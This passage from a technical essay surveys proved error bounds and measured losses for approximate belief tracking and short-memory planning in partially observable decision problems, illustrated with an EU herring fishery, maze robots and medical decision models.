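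Memarzadeh and Boettiger instead solved the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process with noisy yearly estimates. They compared the resulting belief-based policy with two simpler rules that treat each year's estimate as the true stock. Under one rule, the fishery catches everything above the most productive stock level and closes when the stock is below it. Under the other, it catches a fixed share of the estimated stock, 20% below the share that would give the largest sustainable catch. With moderate measurement error, neither rule prevented collapses, while the belief-based policy kept more fish in the sea and earned more. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of memory, because the simpler rules ignore past estimates and also treat the current one as exact.

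## Proved error bounds and measured losses

The guessing game was small enough to solve by hand, so its losses are exact. In most practical problems, computing the exact value is infeasible. Theorems can still bound the loss, and experiments can compare approximations with each other or with exact solutions of small problems.

### Errors that fade as the state changes

The EU's belief about herring is a list of ten probabilities. If it managed six species together, the belief would need a million entries, one for every combination, because the stocks affect one another. A shortcut is to keep six lists of ten and treat the stocks as independent. Each year's update makes the stocks slightly dependent again, and the EU drops that dependence before the next update. This introduces a new error every year, and the errors might accumulate.

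Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 1998, proved that they don't, as long as the hidden state changes randomly enough. They measure the error of an approximate belief q against the exact belief p by relative entropy,

D(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

which is zero only when the two agree. How fast errors fade depends on the mixing rate μ, the smallest overlap between the forecasts of next year's state from any two present states s and s′:

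μ = min_{s, s′} Σ_v min( P(v | s), P(v | s′) ).

The two-level stock that keeps its level with probability 0.9 has forecasts of (0.9, 0.1) from high and (0.1, 0.9) from low, which overlap by μ = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. This is equivalent to setting the new level by a fair coin toss with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaving it unchanged. After a toss, beliefs about the old level no longer matter. Boyen and Koller prove that a year of such change multiplies the relative entropy between two beliefs by at most 1 − μ, here 0.8. A particular test reading can push the beliefs apart again, but readings don't do so on average.

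If each simplification adds an error of at most ε, the expected error after any number of years is at most

ε + (1 − μ)ε + (1 − μ)²ε + … ≤ ε/μ.

That is 5ε when the stock persists with probability 0.9, and 1.7ε when it persists with probability 0.7. There is no limit if the stock never changes, because μ is then zero. Fishing also affects μ. If a heavy quota leaves a high stock high with probability 0.3 and lets a low one recover with probability 0.1, μ is 0.8, because the stock will probably be low next whether it starts high or low. To be safe, the EU would have to use the lowest μ among its ten quotas.

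The theorem is much weaker for a state with many parts. Suppose ten variables each flip independently with probability 0.05 a step. Each has a mixing rate of 0.1, but the rate for all ten together is at most 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, because nearly every variable would have to flip to get from one extreme combination to the other. Boyen and Koller recover the rate of 0.1 by requiring the approximate belief, but not the exact one, to treat the variables as independent. When the parts influence one another, Boyen and Koller prove a rate of at least (μ/r)^q, where each part depends on at most r parts and influences at most q, counting itself.

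A second paper by Boyen and Koller, *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems* (1999), addresses the size of ε by bounding the dependence that one step can create between two parts that start out independent. The bound is 3 · ln N · (1 − c), where N is the number of combined states and c is the overlap between one part's forecasts when only the other part's state differs. If the cod stock can shift the herring forecast by at most one percentage point, and vice versa, the bound for ten levels each is 3 · ln 100 · 0.01, or about 0.14. The paper also covers parts that interact rarely but strongly, such as two cars when one cuts in front of the other. Its algorithm then tracks the two cars together until the dependence has decayed, which happens exponentially fast.

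The 1998 experiments show how far such guarantees are from practice. One network tracks freeway traffic with ten variables, which Boyen and Koller split into independent groups in three ways:

| Grouping | Guaranteed rate | Average measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of five that interact weakly | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 |
| The same groups, split further into four | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 |
| Three groups that ignore the network's structure | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

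With a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸, the theorem's bound on the accumulated error is 25 million times the error of one step. The measured error stayed tiny over a thousand steps, and the approximation ran 15 times faster than exact tracking. The grouping that was worst in theory was still the worst in the measurements. On a model of a water purification plant, the approximation was 31 times faster, with an average error of 0.006. Real observations typically lowered the average error by a lot, although the theorem shows only that they do not increase it on average.

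### Wrong beliefs that cost nothing

These are errors in beliefs, but the EU cares about fish, so the errors have to be converted into a bound on lost expected utility. If two beliefs never differ by more than t in the probability they give any event, a plan's expected utility changes by at most t times the gap between the utilities of the best and worst possible outcomes. Choosing a plan with the wrong belief therefore loses at most twice that amount. This bound assumes the worst case, in which the error shifts probability between the best and worst outcomes.

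Poupart and Boutilier, who measure errors by lost utility, built an example where it is badly misleading. A machine is faulty with probability 0.5 and stamps four parts. The first two go on to separate decisions. The last two are processed or rejected together. Processing them earns 16 if both are sound and 8 if one is, but loses 2,000 if both are faulty. Rejecting them earns 3.3. Each of these two parts is faulty with probability 0.1 if the machine is faulty and 0.05 if it isn't.

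The two parts that must be processed or rejected together are both faulty with probability 0.00625, so processing them is worth 2.3 and the decision maker should reject them. If she treats the two faults as independent, she gets a probability of 0.005625. This small error raises the apparent value of processing to 3.55, so she processes the parts and loses a point on average. The first two parts are far more strongly correlated, because either both have a fault probability of 0.8 or both have a fault probability of 0.1. Ignoring that correlation puts the probability that both are faulty at 0.20 instead of 0.325, an error about 200 times larger. This error doesn't reduce her expected payoff, because she decides about each of those parts separately.

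Someone who can keep only one of the two correlations should therefore keep the weak one, even though keeping the strong one gives a closer belief by all three standard distances, including relative entropy. Poupart and Boutilier repeated the comparison for 1,000 random probabilities that the machine is faulty. Keeping only the strong correlation led to a wrong action in 520 of them, with an average loss of 0.69.

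Their method searches for the correlations worth keeping. Let B be the largest loss the approximation can cause by making the decision maker switch plans once. If she approximates at every step of an endless problem with discount factor β, the total loss is at most B/(1 − β), or 20B for β = 0.95. They tighten this bound by tracking what she would actually do after a switch, since she approximates again at the next step and may switch back. *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs* (Boutilier, 2013) presents a later method that finds looser bounds much faster.

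### How long a memory is long enough

The EU could also compute its belief from recent years only. It would assume that every stock level was equally likely t years ago, update that belief with the real tests and quotas since then, and plan as if the result were correct. This is close to information blocking with t years of memory, except that blocking takes its starting belief from the first year.

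Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, prove that such a short memory can be nearly optimal if the tests are informative. Write ‖x‖ for the sum of the absolute values of a list x, and Ob for the distribution of test readings when the belief is b. The tests are γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′,

‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖.

Different beliefs must therefore predict different readings. For the two-level stock, γ is 0.6 if the test is right 80% of the time, 0.1 if it is right 55% of the time, and zero if it is no better than chance. The condition doesn't restrict how the stock changes or how the quotas affect it. Golowich and colleagues regard this as its main attraction, since a manager can buy better sensors but usually can't change how the system behaves.

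Under this condition, the expected difference between the short-memory belief and the exact one is at most ε once

t ≥ C · ln(S/ε) / γ⁴,

where S is the number of states and C is a constant. Memory needs to grow only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so every further tenfold improvement costs the same number of extra years. For A actions, O possible readings and H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, they can find a strategy within ε of the best in time

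H · (O·A)^(C · ln(SH/ε) / γ⁴).

This is quasipolynomial, meaning the exponent grows only logarithmically with the problem size N. At N = 1,000, N^(log₂ N) is about 10³⁰, while 2^N is about 10³⁰¹.

The theorem also explains why information blocking performed so badly in the five-year example where a heavy quota destroys the stock. The test in that example gave no information about the stock, so γ was zero, and the borrowed starting belief gave a destroyed stock zero probability. The proof needs a starting belief that gives every state positive probability, as a uniform one does.

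The guarantee is too weak to be useful numerically. The proof shows that each reading multiplies a measure of the error by at most 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ on average. With γ = 0.6, the bound on this measure halves about every six trillion readings. A second proof in the same paper needs about a million readings to bring its bound on the expected difference down to 0.034. Boyen and Koller's mixing rate gives a tighter bound on the guessing game. For persistence 0.9 and a memory of three readings, it limits the loss in year five to 0.84 points, but the true loss is 0.008. These constants come from the proof techniques, so the useful part of the bounds is how the required memory grows.

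Kara and Yüksel, in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020), also prove that short-memory policies are nearly optimal, but they assume that the state mixes. According to Golowich and colleagues, it must mix under every action. This excludes a stock that never changes, a case that observability allows. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) reviews this line of work and methods that learn such policies from data.

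### Any summary that predicts well

A window of recent years is one kind of summary, and a more general condition covers the others. For a decision maker who guards against the worst case, *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) defines an approximate information state as any summary that, for every record and action, gives nearly the same range of possible costs and next summaries as the full record. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that planning with such a summary has a bounded loss.

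Similar reasoning works for expected utility. Suppose each year's utility lies between 0 and 1. For every record and choice, let the summary predict this year's expected utility to within ε and the probability of any event concerning next year's summary to within δ. Let e_i be the largest error in the estimated value from year i to the last year n. Then

e_i ≤ ε + (n − i)·δ + e_{i+1},

because a wrong forecast of the next summary can distort the value of the remaining n − i years by at most (n − i)·δ. Adding up the years gives e_1 ≤ nε + n(n − 1)δ/2, and acting on the estimates loses at most twice that. For five years and errors of 0.01, the limit is 0.3 points out of a possible 5. Over fifty years it is 25.5 points out of 50, since the second term grows with the square of the number of years.

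A modeller who designs a history variable can therefore test it by measuring how well it predicts this year's utility and its own next value. Checking every record takes as much work as the exact solution, so in practice she would sample records and get an average error. Golowich and colleagues' theorem also bounds an average error, so the short-memory belief may be far off after an unusual record.

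### Newer conditions and a lost lower bound

Observability requires more than a different distribution of readings for each state. Suppose there are two spawning grounds, each good or bad, and a survey visits one at random each year and correctly reports its condition. The four possible states all give different distributions of readings. But a belief split evenly between "both good" and "both bad" predicts the same distribution as one split evenly between the two mixed states, so γ is zero.

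*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition. A problem is ρ-decodable if a rule, possibly random, can guess the state from a single reading correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the spawning example, the EU can guess the unvisited ground by tossing a coin, so ρ is 0.5. Observable problems are always decodable, with ρ at least a constant times γ². A linear program finds the best ρ quickly, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard in general.

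Their planner works even when old beliefs are slow to fade. It keeps the last L readings, actions and guesses. If it knew when a guess was last right, it could start from that state and update exactly. It doesn't know, so it also keeps a probability distribution over how long ago that was. With a test that is right 80% of the time, all of the last five guesses are wrong only once in 3,125 cases, so L can be small. The running time is a polynomial in the size of the input times

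(C₁·A·O·S·H/ε)^(C₂ · ln(C₃·H/ε) / ρ),

with constants C₁, C₂ and C₃. In effect, they have designed a history variable with a proved limit on its loss. They also construct a problem in which the time for old beliefs to fade grows in proportion to the number of states, so a short window would not have been enough for the earlier proof.

Golowich and colleagues proved that planning for observable problems substantially faster than quasipolynomial time would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They used the same hypothesis to show that the weaker condition on pairs of states, which the spawning survey meets, does not make planning easy. Dobson and colleagues repeat the first result for decodable problems. The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, so these lower bounds no longer stand, and polynomial-time planning for observable problems is an open question again. The step from a fast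 planner to a fast 3-SAT algorithm remains valid. Judging by the form of the bound, a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT with n variables in roughly 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c. It would still be a surprise, because that is far faster than the algorithm that refuted the hypothesis.

The herring model has only ten stock levels, so a planner can also round every belief to a grid. As Golowich and colleagues note, this takes time polynomial in the number of years and exponential only in the number of stock levels. If all ten entries of a belief must be multiples of 0.05, the grid has about ten million beliefs. With ten quotas and ten readings, planning each year on that grid takes about a billion belief updates. A grid that coarse comes with no useful guarantee, and with six species even a single exact belief would have a million entries.

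### Measured losses in mazes and medicine

Nilsson and Höhle (2005), in *Methods for evaluating Decision Problems with Limited Information*, tested how well single policy updating and its relatives work when the decision maker has almost no memory. A robot starts in a random cell of a maze and has ten moves to reach a goal. It earns 1 if it ends there and 0 otherwise. It chooses each move from the current readings of four wall sensors, and forgets everything earlier. There are three goal positions, and both the sensors and the moves can be perfect or noisy, which makes twelve problems. Every method starts from policies that choose at random:

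- Temporal updating is single policy updating in a fixed order, from the last move to the first.
- Greedy search tries updating each policy and keeps only the update that raises expected utility most.
- Simulated annealing works like temporal updating, but for the first three rounds it leaves some probability on the options that look worse.

Because nobody could compute the best strategy for the noisy versions, Nilsson and Höhle also ran single policy updating 500 times on each problem, with the policies in random order.

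| Method | Average over the 12 problems | Second maze, noisy sensors, perfect moves | Average number of messages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.906 | 0.866 | 205 |
| Temporal updating | 0.897 | 0.866 | 136 |
| Greedy search | 0.859 | 0.645 | 380 |
| Random order, best of 500 | 0.914 | 0.934 | not given |
| Random order, average | 0.876 | 0.819 | not given |
| Random order, worst of 500 | 0.705 | 0.464 | not given |

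Simulated annealing came within 1% of the best known value in eleven of the twelve problems and fell 7% short in the other. Temporal updating took about a second and did nearly as well. An unlucky run can do much worse. In the second maze, with perfect sensors and moves, one local optimum reached the goal only 45.5% of the time, although another strategy without memory always reaches it.

The experiment compares search methods and does not measure how much forgetting lowers the score. It includes no robot with full memory, and the best of 500 runs may not be the best memoryless strategy. The scores still limit how large the loss can be. In the three problems with perfect sensors and moves, the best strategies always arrive, so forgetting loses nothing. In the other nine, the best known strategies average 0.886, so full memory could raise that average by at most 0.114.

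Shi and Hansen's *Strategy Representation and Compression for Influence Diagrams* uses belief-state methods to find an exact solution for one maze from Nilsson and Höhle's earlier work. The robot in this maze has 48¹⁰ possible histories, but its optimal strategy is a graph of 44 nodes. The paper doesn't report the strategy's expected utility, which could have supplied part of the missing comparison. The gain from remembering is therefore still unmeasured.

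Shi and Hansen measure the cost of merging histories whose best plans differ slightly. As their algorithm removes a decision, it may pick an option worse than the best by up to a fixed limit if doing so makes the new node a copy of an existing one. On the model of knee replacement, a limit of 0.2 shrank the graph from 143 nodes to 76 and lowered its expected utility from 2.05668 to 2.05655, a loss of less than a thousandth of the limit. They measured this loss by comparison with the exact solution, so the same measurement can't be made for diagrams that are too large to solve. They recommend this kind of merging for making a strategy easier to read and for finding the parts that hardly matter.

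### Rebuilding the model as the years pass

A decision maker can use an approximation for one decision only, then build a new one for the next. Jensen and Nielsen describe this for a LIMID with four decisions. To choose the first, the decision maker assumes that she will remember only one decision back, so the last policy depends on five variables instead of eleven. After acting and seeing what follows, she builds a new LIMID for the second decision from what she now knows. The third and fourth decisions have more relevant information in this LIMID than in the first. Near the end she can solve the original diagram.

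If she starts each new search from the old strategy, the new strategy is at least as good for the record she actually has. On average, then, she does at least as well as if she had followed the first LIMID to the end. The size of the gain depends on the problem, and Jensen and Nielsen give no measurements.

The loss that remains has an exact form. For any way of acting, the total loss is the expected sum, over the decisions, of

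(value of the best option) − (value of the chosen option),

where both values assume perfect play from then on. Rebuilding removes the terms for later decisions that it gets right. It can't change a decision already taken. In the guessing game it removes the whole loss.

By contrast, rebuilding the blocked model every year and following its solution recovers none of the 16 points lost in the example where a heavy quota destroys the stock. The best plan is four years of light quotas and one year of a heavy quota, for 26 points. In year one, a heavy quota scores highest in the blocked model, because the model wrongly predicts that a light quota for one year will restore the stock. The EU therefore sets a heavy quota, which destroys the stock, and it earns 10 points whatever it does next.

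The EU recovers all the lost points if it compares each year's two options in the original model and uses the blocked policies only to predict later years. In year one, a heavy quota is worth 10. A light quota is worth 18, because the blocked policies would follow it with a light year and a heavy one before the stock collapses, so the EU fishes lightly. The same comparison favours a light quota in years two, three and four, and a heavy one in year five, which gives the full 26 points. The blocked policies were poor, but they were good enough to rank each year's options correctly because the original model described the fish stock accurately. A LIMID keeps the original probability tables, so rebuilding one avoids the false recovery that ruined the first version.

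### Are cheap approximations good enough?

Wu and colleagues' memory states and Hankimaa and colleagues' single policy updating nearly always reached or came close to the optimum on random problems, and temporal updating did almost as well as the best known strategies in the mazes. These results look encouraging, but several features of the tests favor the approximations, which may do worse on other problems.

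Many of the diagrams have random probability tables, under which the influence of the starting state tends to fade quickly. Suppose a variable has two states, and its probabilities of moving to the first state from each present state, p and q, are drawn at random between 0 and 1. The mixing rate is 1 − |p − q|, which averages two thirds. After four such steps, the influence of the starting state has shrunk to about 1% on average. For a stock that persists with probability 0.9, it is still 41%. A method that ignores the distant past will therefore do well on the random problem mainly because the distant past matters little there, whereas stocks of fish, machines and diseases usually persist.

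The problems are also small, because measuring a loss requires solving the problem exactly, which limits its size. Larger tests, such as the mazes, compare the methods against another approximation, so a loss that all the methods share goes undetected.

Results are worse on problems that researchers chose because the past matters. In Wu and colleagues' test with 50 events, the learned memory earned only about three quarters of the possible reward. The simple rules in Memarzadeh and Boettiger's fishery failed to prevent collapses, though these rules also treated each noisy estimate as exact. The loss for van Gerven and Díez's tumour policy is unknown.

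The theorems predict losses this uneven. Forgetting loses little when the state changes quickly or each observation reveals a lot, and when a bad choice can be corrected the following year. A herring fishery meets none of these conditions, because a depleted stock recovers slowly, the EU observes it only through a noisy test, and a catch can't be undone. A loss measured on random diagrams is therefore a poor guide to the loss in a fishery.
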